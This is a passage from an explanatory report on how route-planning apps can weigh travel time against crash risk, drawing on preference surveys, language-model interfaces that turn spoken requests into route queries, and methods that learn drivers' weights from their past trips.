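These methods assume that people have a w before anyone asks for it. One reason to doubt this is that the risks are so small. Rizzi and Ortúzar describe a survey in which many people could not tell that a 1 in 100 chance is greater than a 1 in 200 chance. A death on an ordinary trip is thousands of times less likely than either. Rizzi and Ortúzar therefore used the number of accidents per year, but Veisten, Flügel and colleagues (2013) write in *Valuing casualty risk reductions from estimated baseline risk* that most people don't know that number for the roads they use.

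Another reason is that the wording can make the same difference look like a gain or a loss. "Would you drive ten minutes longer to avoid eight points of risk?" starts from A, so the ten minutes are a loss. "Would you accept eight more points of risk to save ten minutes?" starts from C, so they are a gain. Suppose a driver counts every loss one and a half times and has a w of 1.5. Starting from A, the driver counts the ten extra minutes as 15 and the added safety as 12, and stays with A. Starting from C, the driver counts the ten minutes saved as 10 and the lost safety as 18, and stays with C. For drivers who weigh losses this way, the answer depends on the wording whenever w is between about 0.83 and 1.88.

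A factor of 1.5 is realistic for travel time. Xu, Zhou and Xu estimated a factor of 1.51 in a 2011 study of human travellers, who chose between two routes with uncertain travel times. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with that study. The prediction errors it lists imply that about 64% of the travellers chose one particular route when the reference point, the travel time that separates gains from losses, was 30 minutes, but only 22% did at 35 minutes, 16% at 40 and 27% at 50. These choices involved the risk of delay, not of crashes, so they are indirect evidence about w.

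Han and colleagues also gave route choices to 3,000 simulated travellers run on GPT-5, a language model. Between 63% and 68% chose the more reliable route when the routes differed in how early the traveller might arrive, but only 25% to 48% did when they differed in how late. This resembles the human pattern. However, the instructions described each traveller as, for example, cautious or adventurous, so the results can't show how a real driver would choose.

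Experiencing a route can also change people's choices. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), 103 people chose between a route that always took five minutes and one that could take anywhere from two to seven. They made some choices by driving and others in an online questionnaire. Their choices differed significantly between the two settings, and driving seemed to make them more willing to accept the uncertain route. A weight based on a questionnaire may therefore not predict what the same person would choose in the car.

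People also want different things on different trips. Hendawi and colleagues asked 58 adults around two American universities to weight five kinds of route in four situations. In the morning, they favoured the fastest route. At night, women favoured the safest and men slightly preferred the fastest. On holiday and shopping trips, both favoured scenery and services. In *HappyRouting* (2024), a study of a planner that seeks emotionally pleasant roads, most drivers wanted the longer, more pleasant route only if they were not in a hurry. One cyclist in *Crowdsourced cycling data applications to estimate noise pollution exposure during urban cycling* takes quieter roads when riding with children so that they can hear instructions.

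But this doesn't prove that w itself changes. Someone who chooses a fast road in the morning may have the goal of being at work by nine, not a higher weight on time. Someone who chooses a safer road at night may have the same w as during the day but face more danger. And a parent with children in the car is deciding about more people's safety. A planner that included the deadline, the time of day and the passengers could account for some of these differences without changing w.

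### Trip profiles and visible consequences

An app can store a profile with its own weight for each kind of trip, such as commuting, driving at night or travelling with children. This fits the survey by Hendawi and colleagues. A user could set each profile by answering a question or two about a typical trip, but more profiles mean more questions, and the app has to detect which profile applies. It could start a new profile with the weight from a similar one and ask the user only when the two best routes are closely matched.

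The app can also store a range instead of a single number. If the answers put a driver's w between 1.5 and 3, C is better than A and B throughout the range, so the app can recommend it without asking. If the range is 1 to 2, the app can show both A and C and let the driver decide. Small inconsistencies in the driver's answers are then harmless, unless the answers fall on both sides of the rate at which the best route changes.

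An app can deal with the ambiguity of sliders more directly by showing the route it would choose as the user moves the slider, with the minutes added and the risk avoided. The user can then adjust the setting until the route looks right, without having to know what 70% means. *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes* describes a choice experiment with food delivery riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen, in which information about each route's crash safety led riders to choose safer routes even when these were longer.

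Small risks are easier to understand when the app adds them up over a year. Suppose one point of risk is one crash per million trips and someone makes the same trip 250 times a year. Choosing C instead of A would then prevent eight crashes per million trips. Over the year, it would reduce this driver's chance of a crash by about 1 in 500 and add almost 42 hours of travel. But yearly figures can influence the answer, because 42 hours sounds like far more than ten minutes a day. The app could show both versions and ask again if the driver's answers differ.

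## Can people give their preferences in ordinary words?

Yes, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) can turn a request in ordinary words into a query for a route planner. In tests, these models identified what a person cares about more accurately than how much they care about it. The planner returns a valid route even when the model has misinterpreted the request, so the user may not notice the mistake.

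Typing or speaking a sentence takes less effort than answering a series of choice questions. Yang, Xue and Chen (2026) argue in *ChatPlanner* that it also suits the way travellers think. Someone with a pushchair at rush hour knows their situation, but may not know how to rate accessibility on a scale.

### From one sentence to a query

Suppose a driver says, "get me there quickly, but nothing scary, I have my mother in the car". "There" refers to a destination the driver has already mentioned. The driver gives no deadline, so the program can't treat "quickly" as a time limit and would most naturally translate it into a weight on travel time.

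"Nothing scary" is harder to translate. The word "nothing" suggests a ban, which would apply to the worst stretch of the route rather than the route's total. But the driver hasn't defined "scary", which could mean crash risk, streets with a lot of crime, or roads that frighten passengers even though few people crash there.

The words about the mother state a fact, not a preference. She may be the one who gets frightened, or the driver may want to take fewer risks with a passenger. A language model might also infer that she is old and needs a smooth ride, though the driver said neither.

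These readings can lead to different routes. The three legal routes from the earlier examples were A (20 minutes, 10 points of crash risk), B (26 minutes, 6.5 points) and C (30 minutes, 2 points). Suppose that A joins a fast motorway and C crosses a high bridge, both of which frighten the mother.

| Reading of "nothing scary" | Query | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat less crash risk | lowest time + 1 × risk | A |
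| Much less crash risk | lowest time + 3 × risk | C |
| No frightening roads | lowest time without fast motorways or high bridges | B |

The last reading fits the words best. It needs no new number, but it needs a list of frightening roads, which most maps don't have. The other two readings use crash risk, which a planner is more likely to have, but the program must then choose a w, which could be the driver's stored weight, a default or the language model's guess.

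### How existing programs choose the numbers

*Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (Zhe, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives each attribute one of only three values: 0 if the user doesn't mention it, 0.5 for a moderate preference, and 1 for a strong one, which the program is meant to treat as a hard constraint. "Nothing scary" would probably give danger a 1, but a constraint on danger needs a limit, such as 3 points of risk, and the driver gave none.

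ChatPlanner, which plans trips on London's public transport, gives each request four scores between 0 and 1, for accessibility, crowding, safety and sightseeing. Yang and colleagues trained its language model on examples with scores based on travel research. An elderly traveller, for instance, gets 0.9 for accessibility, 0.85 for avoiding crowds and 0.9 for safety. The program ignores scores below 0.6 and keeps at most the two highest.

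The planner then looks for Pareto-optimal routes on travel time, number of transfers and the two selected attributes, and the user chooses among them. This avoids having to convert a safety score of 0.9 into minutes. But the search is slow, averaging about 50 seconds with four attributes and almost nine minutes with five, so a user who mentions three concerns has to bring one of them up again in a follow-up message.

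### Filling in a query or proposing a route

In both of these systems, the language model fills in a query and a search algorithm finds the route. An exact algorithm can guarantee that the route exists on its map, meets every limit in the query and that no other such route scores better, but the query may not match what the user meant.

A language model can also propose the route itself. A separate program can then check whether the route meets the limits, but a route that passes may not be the best one.

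The system by Zhe and colleagues divides the work among several agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions and tools. One agent reads the request and another breaks it into tasks. Others choose places to visit, look up conditions such as flooding, and call a search algorithm for the route. A final agent checks that the whole trip stays within its limits, such as total time. The algorithm guarantees only that its routes are within a chosen margin of the Pareto-optimal ones.

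Zhe and colleagues tested how well this system reads requests, using GPT-4o and 100 requests about artificial maps. They scored it with F1, which is 1 only if the system finds every item and adds no wrong ones. The system scored 0.788 on preferences, compared with 0.738 for the same model with simple instructions. Both scored 1 on explicit route constraints, such as avoiding toll roads. Real requests would probably be harder, because GPT-4o wrote the test requests and the researchers replaced the ambiguous ones.

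Zhe and colleagues also changed one request to see whether the route would change. Asking for more scenery reduced the scenic cost (a measure of how little scenery a route has) from 9.42 to 4.22, but raised the toll cost from 1.70 to 7.25. Asking for a safer route changed nothing. They conclude that the original route was already the safest, but its danger cost was 7.54, compared with 7.41 for the route produced by a request to minimise distance. The program may have kept the original route because of its low tolls, but a user who asked for safety would not have learned that a safer route existed.

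In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) had a language model propose the routes. The task was to find a short tour of every city on a list, sometimes split over several days with a different starting city each day. The system matches the request to a known type of problem, fills in a template and prompts the model for a tour. It checks the tour against the constraints and, if necessary, prompts the model to correct it. For unfamiliar problems, the model writes the template and checks its own answer.

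With these checks, GPT-4 Turbo produced a valid tour in 95.4% of 800 attempts, compared with 85.6% without them. Asking the model for further improvements shortened the tours by 5% to 9% on average, depending on the type of problem. Most of the models Shim and Wei tried struggled with more than 15 to 20 cities, often producing tours that left cities out or visited them twice. The checks caught these errors even when the model couldn't correct them.

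Shim and Wei did not compare the tours with the shortest possible ones, so the results don't show how good the valid tours were. For a single tour of ten cities, a computer could compare all 181,440 possible tours. The tests also don't show whether a model can balance personal preferences, because the only goal was to minimise distance.

In *LLMAP*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on 1,000 artificial requests to run errands on the way from an airport to a university, in 27 cities. When the model Gemma 2 9B planned the trips itself, it completed 53% of the errands, and 22% of its routes violated opening hours. When the model only filled in the query and a search algorithm planned the trips, the routes completed 94% of the errands and none violated opening hours.

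Even so, the system with the search algorithm exceeded users' time limits by about 15 minutes on average. The language model had misread 7% of the limits, and the overruns disappeared when Yuan and colleagues ran the algorithm without it. The algorithm probably kept to the limits it was given, some of which were wrong.

Giving a language model access to a planner doesn't fully solve the problem if the model also handles the results. Yang and colleagues let GPT-5 call Google Maps and search other planners' websites for 45 trips in London. Only 35% of its 52 routes were usable, compared with 99% of ChatPlanner's 73. GPT-5 suggested buses that did not serve the traveller's route, and listed one trip of more than 80 minutes as 23 minutes. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a search algorithm that works directly on the timetable avoids them.

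One advantage of using a language model as a planner is that it may know things missing from the map data. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), a model asked for a walk with many food options chose a route through Hardware Lane, an alley known for its restaurants, even though the alley was not on the list of places it had received. This is a single example, but a program could let the model suggest places and use a search algorithm to connect them.

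### Do the scores match what people meant?

Yang and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who each wrote ten travel requests before learning which four preferences the program could recognise. The participants then used written guidelines and examples to score their own requests on those preferences. The table shows how closely different versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, matched their scores. The middle column gives the share of requests for which the model selected exactly the right preferences, up to two per request.

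| Version of the model | Right preferences selected | Average error per score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.2% | 0.41 |
| With five similar requests as examples | 55.0% | 0.14 |
| With extra training | 61.7% | 0.11 |
| With both | 67.5% | 0.10 |

So even the best version would start from the wrong preferences for about a third of requests. It still did far better than a program that looks for keywords. In a related test, which counted every preference with a score of at least 0.6, the best model got 72.5% of requests entirely right and the keyword program got 24.2%. The keyword program had no entry for "grandmother", for example, whereas a language model can infer that someone travelling with their grandmother may care about safety.

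Perfect agreement may be impossible, because people also read the same request differently. Three other people scored the requests, and their agreement with each other and with the writers ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 across the four preferences, where 1 is perfect. The best model's agreement with the writers was 0.78 on a similar measure. This suggests the model inferred the writers' preferences from the requests about as well as another person would.

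But these scores measure how important something is to a traveller, not how much time they would give up for it. A traveller could score safety at 0.9 and still refuse a ten-minute detour. Yang and colleagues therefore showed participants routes for 78 of their trips. In 68% of cases, participants preferred a route that ChatPlanner found and a planner considering only time and transfers did not.

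This is encouraging, but ChatPlanner probably had an advantage because it offers more routes. In a separate test on 30 trips, it found an average of 17 routes per trip, while the simpler planner found fewer than two. The safety and crowding figures were also simulated, so a route with a good safety score was not necessarily safe.

### Vague words and invented preferences

Words rarely specify an exact weight. Yuan and colleagues note that "I am in a hurry" could mean a distance weight anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. In their tests, language models could distinguish low, medium and high weights, but little finer than that. When the true weight was between 0.4 and 0.6, the models' estimates clustered around 0.5.

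This may be enough for many trips, but it fails when the best route changes within that range. If a driver's weights are 0.4 on time and 0.6 on risk, w is 1.5 and the best of the three routes is C. A program that rounds both weights to 0.5 uses a w of 1 and recommends A, which has five times the risk of C.

Models also infer preferences that nobody expressed. Yang and colleagues wrote 30 neutral requests, such as "I need to get from Temple Fortune Lane to Suffolk Road by 10:54". The unchanged Llama model gave them an average safety score of 0.96, almost the highest possible. The program can therefore hardly distinguish neutral requests from those of people who are particularly worried about safety, although one could defend the score because most people want to be safe whether they mention it or not. Extra training and examples brought the average down to about 0.5, which is why ChatPlanner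 ignores scores below 0.6. That threshold can also remove a mild preference that the user really has.

Models can also add constraints that the user never stated. When Yuan and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, some treated a request to go "to the supermarket and the library" as requiring that order. In another example, a user asked the program to "quickly" find something, and the model treated this as a preference for a fast route.

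The result can also depend heavily on wording. In tests by Zhe and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.377 on preferences when generic instructions told it to reason step by step, and 0.788 on the same user requests when the instructions gave detailed rules for assigning weights. These tests varied the developer's instructions, but users' wording could matter too. Developers could test this by replacing "nothing scary" with "keep it calm" or "no frightening roads" and checking whether the route changes. A change isn't always an error, because different words can express different wishes, but equivalent phrases should produce the same route.

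### Google's Ask Maps

The best-known product of this kind is Ask Maps, which Google launched on 12 March 2026. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) describes it as a conversational way to get answers to real-world questions, using Gemini models. It was first available in the United States and India, according to Location Business News' *Google Maps Rolls Out AI-Powered 'Ask Maps' and Major Immersive Navigation Overhaul*.

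Many published examples are about finding a place rather than comparing routes. SiliconANGLE's *Google Maps makes navigation easier with conversational 'Ask Maps' feature* (2026) mentions a user who wants to charge a phone without a long wait for coffee. It adds that, from the start, people could also use Ask Maps to plan trips.

On 6 August, Google's *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) announced food ordering and real-time public transport information for Ask Maps, and mentioned that people had used it to plan a scenic three-hour motorcycle ride. A day later, Google's *Ask Maps is rolling out in Australia* (2026) presented trip planning as one of the main uses of Ask Maps. A request for a scenic ride expresses a preference about the route, but it is unclear from the example whether "scenic" became a weight in a route calculation or helped a language model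 choose stops.

Google calls Ask Maps' answers personalised. The Next Web's *Google's biggest Maps update in a decade* reports that Ask Maps weights them using saved places and past searches, so someone who has often searched for vegan restaurants may get different suggestions. This is a press description, and it concerns choices of place, not how many minutes a driver would give up for safety. It is unclear whether users can see or directly correct a preference that Ask Maps has inferred. They can reject a suggestion in a follow-up message, but this may not remove the assumption behind it.

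Google launched a separate feature, Immersive Navigation, on the same day. According to Location Business News, it shows how alternative routes differ, for example in tolls and traffic. Drivers can then judge the trade-off themselves without seeing a weight.

### Reading the interpretation back

A program can catch many misunderstandings by telling the user how it interpreted the request before it chooses a route. Yuan and colleagues show conversations in which users add a missing deadline or correct a misreading of "quickly". They don't measure how often users notice these errors or how much the corrections improve the routes. ChatPlanner also lets users change their preferences, but only after it presents its first set of routes.

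The program should name the roads it will avoid and the time this adds. Repeating the driver's own words would not help much, because the driver will probably agree to "a quick route with nothing scary" whichever interpretation the program has chosen. For the driver with the mother, it could report that it is avoiding fast motorways and high bridges, and that the trip will take 26 minutes instead of 20. If the driver replies that motorways are fine, the program can switch to A and save six minutes.

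Confirming every request would be annoying and could be distracting on the road. As with an uncertain weight, the program needs to confirm a request only if plausible readings of it lead to different routes, and it should do so before the car sets off. Some people may still agree without listening, so showing both routes could work better than a yes-or-no question.

The program also has to decide how long to keep the answer. The ban on high bridges may reflect the mother's fear rather than the driver's. If the program stored it as the driver's preference, the program would add detours to trips the driver makes alone. It could instead save the ban in a profile for trips with the mother, and let the driver view and delete it.

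## Can weights be learned from the routes people take?

Weights can be partly learned from the routes people take. A single trip usually narrows a driver's trade-off rate to a range, and more trips narrow it further only if they involve different trade-offs. Planners that learn from past trips predict people's routes better than planners that always choose the fastest one, but they still get about half of the routes wrong. Routes also depend on habit, on what the driver knows and on what the app suggests, so a learned weight can differ from the one the driver would give if asked.

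### What one trip shows

Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. Suppose a driver could have taken any of the three legal routes from the earlier examples, A (20 minutes, 10 points of risk), B (26 minutes, 6.5 points) or C (30 minutes, 2 points), and took C. If the driver chooses the route with the lowest weighted sum of time and risk, C's sum was no higher than A's, so w is at least 1.25 minutes per point. Comparing C with B adds nothing, because it only requires w to be at least 0.89. The trip therefore sets a lower limit on w but no upper limit. The cautious driver, with a w of 3, would have taken C, and so would someone with a w of 30.

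An upper limit has to come from a different trip, because choosing C again, however often, would only give the same lower limit. Suppose the same driver later takes a 20-minute route with 6 points of risk instead of a 30-minute route with 2 points. The slower route would have added 2.5 minutes for each point avoided, so w is at most 2.5. Together, the two trips put w between 1.25 and 2.5.

If the driver takes B, no value of w fits the choice, because B is at least as good as A only if w is at least 1.71, and at least as good as C only if w is at most 0.89. The driver might have chosen B because they care less about risk once a route is fairly safe, have only 27 minutes, or need to buy bread on the way. The program receives the same trip data in all three cases.

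### Searching for weights that explain a trip

With ten attributes instead of two, a program has to search for the weights. Funke, Laue and Storandt (2016), in *Deducing individual driving preferences for user-aware navigation*, turned this search into a linear program, which is a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. For a trip T, the program looks for a list of weights α such that

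α · c(T) ≤ α · c(p) for every route p with the same start and destination,

where c is a route's total on each attribute, no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

A real map has too many routes to list, so the program guesses weights, checks them with Dijkstra's algorithm and rules out those that fail. The earlier test for which shortcuts a map needs works the same way.

On the invented map from S to T, suppose someone drove S–Q–T, which takes 14 minutes and has 2 points of risk. The program first puts all the weight on time, and Dijkstra's algorithm returns S–P–T, which takes 9 minutes and has 7 points. The trip is at least as good as S–P–T only if w is 1 or more, so the program tries w = 1. Both routes now total 16 and S–P–Q–T totals 17, so no route beats the trip and the program stops.

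Any w of 1 or more explains this trip, and the program returns whichever value it finds. *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* warns that two drivers with the same preferences could get different weights even after driving the same route. A difference between two people's learned weights may therefore not reflect a difference in their preferences.

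The larger problem is that many real trips are not optimal under any weights. The same paper covers 1,306,392 trips in Denmark and four attributes: travel time, congestion, number of intersections and how built-up the surroundings were. The search found weights that made the trip optimal for only 590,251 of them, or 45%.

For the rest, the paper looks for the weights that minimize δ, the amount by which the chosen route is worse than the best one. For the driver who took B, this gives a w of 1.25 and a δ of 1.625 minutes. But a planner using this w would offer the driver A or C, never B.

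On average, routes computed from the recovered weights covered 74% of the road segments in the actual trip, compared with 70% for the fastest route. That is a small gain, given that the program had fitted the weights to the same trip it was reproducing. On long trips the gain almost disappeared, perhaps because time matters more to people when they drive far.

### Splitting a trip into parts

A trip can look irrational because the driver stopped somewhere, so the Danish study also tried splitting trips into parts. The program finds the longest first part that some set of weights can explain, then repeats the process from the end of that part, and may use different weights each time. Every trip can be split this way if the number of intersections is one of the attributes, because no route between the two ends of a single road segment has fewer intersections than the segment itself.

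On the invented map, no value of w explains the whole route S–P–Q–T. But S–P–Q takes 5 minutes with 4 points of risk, while the direct road from S to Q takes 7 minutes with 1 point. A driver with a w of up to two thirds would choose S–P–Q, so the program splits the trip at Q and infers that the driver was in a hurry.

The program could also have split the trip at P. From there, the driver went to T through Q, which takes 8 minutes with 2 points of risk, although the direct road takes 5 minutes with 4 points. That choice requires a w of at least 1.5. So the same trip fits both a hurried driver who stopped at Q and a cautious driver who stopped at P. The program picks Q only because its rule favors the longest first part.

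The split points often mark real stops. The study joined consecutive trips by the same vehicle if the break between them lasted about half an hour or less, then hid the breaks from the program. The program placed a split exactly at 58% of the breaks and within two road segments of more than 80%. It also made more than twice as many splits as there were breaks, but the extra splits were not all mistakes. One marked a detour to a petrol station.

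In *Inferring Routing Preferences of Bicyclists from Sparse Sets of Trajectories*, Oehrlein, Förster and colleagues (2018) prefer to find the one weight for the whole trip that requires the fewest splits. They object that an earlier method by Funke, Laue and Storandt, which cuts an unexplained trip into equal halves, creates artificial split points and gives each part its own weights. Their own method handles only two attributes, so they used the distance on road types that a group of cyclists seemed to favour and the distance on all other types.

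They applied it to rides that cyclists around Bonn had recorded and shared online. One mountain biker's 51-kilometre ride fitted best with a weight that implies accepting detours of up to 63% to stay on favoured roads. But no weight shared by all mountain bikers did better than plain distance, and the same was true of ordinary cyclists. Racing cyclists did have a useful shared weight, but it implied detours of only about 6%. Oehrlein and colleagues suggest using smaller groups or learning a weight for each person.

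### Planners that learned from one person

*A Route Advice Agent that Models Driver Preferences* (Rogers, Fiechter and Langley, 1999) describes the Adaptive Route Advisor, which shows the driver at least two routes and learns from which one they select. The driver can also ask for a variation, such as a route with fewer turns. If the current weights favour a route that the driver rejected, the program raises the weights on attributes where the selected route is better and lowers the weights on those where it is worse, in proportion to the difference.

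Rogers and colleagues tested the learning method on paper with 24 people, who each ranked four routes for each of 20 trips around Palo Alto, giving 120 comparisons between pairs of routes per person. A single set of weights for everyone predicted these comparisons about as well as guessing. Personal weights did better for every participant, but the researchers still call them "far from perfect".

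Some of the personal weights were negative, as if the person wanted a longer drive. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to the routes people were asked to compare. Each route was the best on some attribute, so nobody had the chance to reject one just because it was longer. The weights may fit those comparisons well, but they could lead a planner to add unnecessary kilometres on another trip.

Seven years later, Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz, in *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)*, avoided weights on attributes. Their planner divides the duration of the fastest route by that of the driver's actual trip, averages this ratio over past trips, and multiplies the travel times of familiar roads by it. If the ratio is 0.8, for example, a familiar road that takes ten minutes counts as eight. The planner then chooses a familiar route if it takes no more than 25% longer than an unfamiliar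 one.

In a test on 2,517 trips by 102 drivers in the Seattle area, TRIP predicted each trip from the others. Its route matched the actual one, overlapping for at least 95% of the distance, in 46.6% of cases. The fastest route matched in 34.5% of cases, and the route from a conventional planner that ignored the time of day matched in 30%. Only 10.8% of the trips had the same driver and endpoints as another trip, so TRIP was not just repeating old trips.

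TRIP is easy to personalise because it works without information about why a driver likes a road. For the same reason, what it learns about a driver doesn't help in a city they have never visited. It also stops being personal once the driver has used every road nearby, since all of them then get the same discount.

In *Navigation Made Personal*, Delling, Goldberg and colleagues (2015) learned settings that do carry over to new places. They started from the Bing Maps cost function, which has more than 50 parameters for things such as speeds, delays and turns. Their program changes one parameter at a time and keeps the change if the computed routes match the driver's trips better. Single changes often have no effect because many settings produce identical routes, so the program then tries changing several parameters together.

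The data came from 34,708 trips by 85 drivers in the Washington state area. The score was the share of a trip's GPS points within ten metres of the computed route. On trips the program had not learned from, the average score rose by 0.054, or 7.5%. For the driver who gained the most, it rose from 0.479 to 0.713.

Delling and colleagues also generated artificial trips from a cost function that they hid from the program. After only 64 of these trips, the program's routes for new trips were almost 99% correct. For the real drivers, the published gains imply an average score of roughly 0.77 after learning. The program can evidently find the right parameters when a fixed cost function determines the routes. The remaining errors with real drivers probably have other causes, such as errands, changing goals or road features that the map doesn't record.

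### Giving every route a probability

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that would make observed behaviour look like good choices. A reward is the negative of a cost, so a route with a lower cost has a higher reward. The linear program does this too, but it requires every trip to be optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead give every route a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

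P(route) = exp(reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all routes, with reward = −(a × time + b × risk).

This is the logit model used in choice experiments, applied to all the routes between two points. Adding one unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The problem can now be solved even though the driver takes B, because the model treats B as less likely than A or C rather than impossible.

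The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derive this formula. Many sets of probabilities would produce the same average time and risk as the driver's past trips. They choose the set with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, so that no route gets a higher probability for any reason other than its attributes.

To learn a and b, the program compares the driver's trips with the model's predictions. Suppose it starts with a = b = 0.2, so w = b / a = 1, and the driver takes C.

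1. The rewards of A, B and C are −6, −6.5 and −6.4, which gives them probabilities of 44%, 27% and 29%.
2. With these probabilities, the model predicts an average of 24.5 minutes and 6.7 points of risk.
3. The actual trip took 30 minutes and had 2 points, which is 5.5 more minutes and 4.7 fewer points than predicted.
4. The program multiplies these differences by a small step, such as 0.01. It lowers a by 0.055 to 0.145, because the driver seems to mind time less than it assumed, and raises b by 0.047 to 0.247.

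The new w is 1.7, and the probability of C is 46%. If the program kept repeating these steps for this one trip, a would fall below zero, as if the driver enjoyed long drives. The program needs trips on which the driver chose different routes. Suppose the driver makes the same journey ten times and takes A three times, B once and C six times. The predicted averages match the driver's actual averages of 26.6 minutes and 4.85 points when a is about 0.86 and b is about 1.17, so w is about 1.35.

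On a real map, the program cannot go through the routes one by one, so it works backwards from the destination and adds up the exponential terms at each junction. It still compares whole routes. Some earlier methods assigned probabilities separately at each junction, which can give equally good routes different probabilities. For example, if one road out of a junction leads straight to the destination and the other later splits in two, three equally good routes can get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

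Ziebart and colleagues trained a model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a fifth of the usable trips and testing it on the other 7,403. In 53% of the test trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 43% for a planner based on expected travel times. Other learning methods reached 47% to 51%. The model used the same weights for all 25 drivers, so the study shows that people's routes reflect more than a wish to save time, but not how much drivers differ.

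### Google's worldwide study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied these ideas to roads worldwide, using a method called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). Calculating probabilities for all routes is slow, while assuming that people always take the best route is fast but works badly for odd trips. RHIP calculates probabilities for a limited number of steps from each point on the driver's route, and assumes the best route from there on. With ten steps, it trained 70% faster than the method by Ziebart and colleagues and predicted routes slightly better.

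The researchers trained RHIP on 110 million trips and tested it on another 10 million, all from a two-week period. The largest model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them tied to specific places on the map, with one for each possible move from one road segment to the next. Training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

The main comparison was with a planner that minimised the estimated time of arrival (ETA) plus penalties that experts had tuned by hand for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A route counted as correct only if it matched the actual trip exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of correct routes rose from 42.8% with this planner to 49.6% with learned weights, a relative gain of about 16%. The fastest route was correct in 38.9% of cases.

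An exact match is a strict test, because a single different side street makes a route count as wrong. The score rose less, from 0.691 to 0.721, on a measure of overlap that gives partial credit. The paper's summary also reports a 16% to 24% improvement "at a global scale", but the 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters in only nine test areas.

The tests in those nine areas also show which parts of the model improved the results for cars:

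| Method | Routes predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| RHIP, weights on attributes | 45.5% |
| RHIP, neural network on attributes | 46.3% |
| RHIP, separate number for each move on the map | 49.3% |
| RHIP, neural network and separate numbers | 50.3% |

Weights on attributes account for just over a third of the improvement over the hand-tuned planner. Most of the rest depends on numbers for individual places. Such a number shows that drivers use a road more or less than its attributes would suggest, but not whether they find it dangerous, ugly or hard to turn out of. A planner could predict routes very well this way without a safety weight that a user could inspect or change.

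### The gate in Nottingham

The separate numbers can also correct mistakes in the map. One road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed. Because of the gate, the map wrongly marked the road as private and gave it a large penalty, which would have sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model learned a large bonus for the road that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a stretch that the map wrongly showed as open to cars.

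A clear advantage of learning from behaviour is that nobody had to report these errors. But the model can't distinguish a map error from a rule that people ignore. If the road in Nottingham had been private and many drivers had trespassed, the model could have learned the same bonus. A similar road in Syracuse is sometimes closed, so a permanent bonus there could occasionally lead a driver to a closed road.

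### From regions to individuals

The Google model has a separate part for each region of the world, trained on that region. A part trained on one region did worse in the others, which suggests that local habits and conditions matter. But the model doesn't learn individual preferences, so two neighbours who ask for the same route at the same time get the same result, even if one of them hates motorways.

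Using the same rewards for everyone reduces computation. Google can calculate the reward of each move on the map once, store it, and prepare one contraction hierarchy for all users. Personal rewards would bring back the problem of preparing a map for each user's weights.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* suggests personalisation as a possible next step, perhaps with a hierarchical model. Such a model would start each driver with the region's weights and adjust them as the driver recorded more trips. A new user with three trips would get weights close to the region's, while someone with three hundred could get quite different ones. The empirical Bayes method similarly keeps estimates for roads with few crashes close to the average for similar roads.

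On 13 July, Berkovich (2026) announced in *Waze rolls out new customization features and more Gemini updates* that Waze was rolling out personalised navigation worldwide on Android and iPhones. For example, someone who prefers motorways to local streets with many stops will see motorway routes first.

According to Waze's help page *Get personalized navigation*, the app personalizes routes using past drives and the routes a driver did and did not select. It might avoid a street the driver always goes around, include their usual motorway exit, or choose main roads over back streets. The feature doesn't work everywhere, and it needs enough past drives to learn from.

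Waze personalises routes by default. Drivers can turn this off in the settings under "Navigation", "Personalization" and "Personalized navigation", and a separate switch controls personalised arrival times. Waze does not base personalised routes on drives that someone has deleted from their history.

The announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain how the app turns past drives into a ranking. It may learn weights on attributes, discount familiar roads as TRIP did, or do something else. If the app wrongly infers that a driver likes back streets, the driver can select other routes, delete drives or turn the feature off, but the help page mentions no way to see or correct that inference.

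### Habit, ignorance and the app's own suggestions

All these methods treat each trip as a choice among the available routes, but commuters don't choose a route every time they travel. Someone might compare routes in their first week at a new job and then drive the same way 250 times a year. A program that counts each trip as a separate choice assigns more and more confidence to a preference that the driver last considered years ago.

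Heavy use of a road is also poor evidence that people like it. Oehrlein and colleagues give the example of three cities connected by three roads, where the road between two of them may be busy only because many people live in one and work in the other. Methods that compare a trip with other routes between the same endpoints avoid this mistake, but TRIP partly makes it because it favors any road the driver has used before.

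Ignorance of alternatives can be more misleading. Suppose a driver has a w of 1.5 but has never heard of route C. The driver's weighted total is 35 minutes for A and 35.75 for B, so the driver takes A. A program that assumes the driver considered all three routes infers that w is at most 1.25 and keeps recommending A, although the driver would have preferred C, which has a total of 33. Letchner and colleagues admit that they could not tell preference from ignorance in their data, though they expected few problems because the drivers were local residents.

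A driver may also know all the routes but misjudge their risks. If the cautious driver, with a w of 3, believes that A has 4 points of risk instead of 10, the driver will count A as 32 minutes and C as 36. The driver then takes A, and the program wrongly infers that the driver cares little about safety. Safety is an especially hard weight to learn from trips because drivers can see how long a road takes, but hardly anyone knows its crash rate. None of these studies lists crash risk among its attributes, so they don't show how many minutes anyone would give up to avoid a crash.

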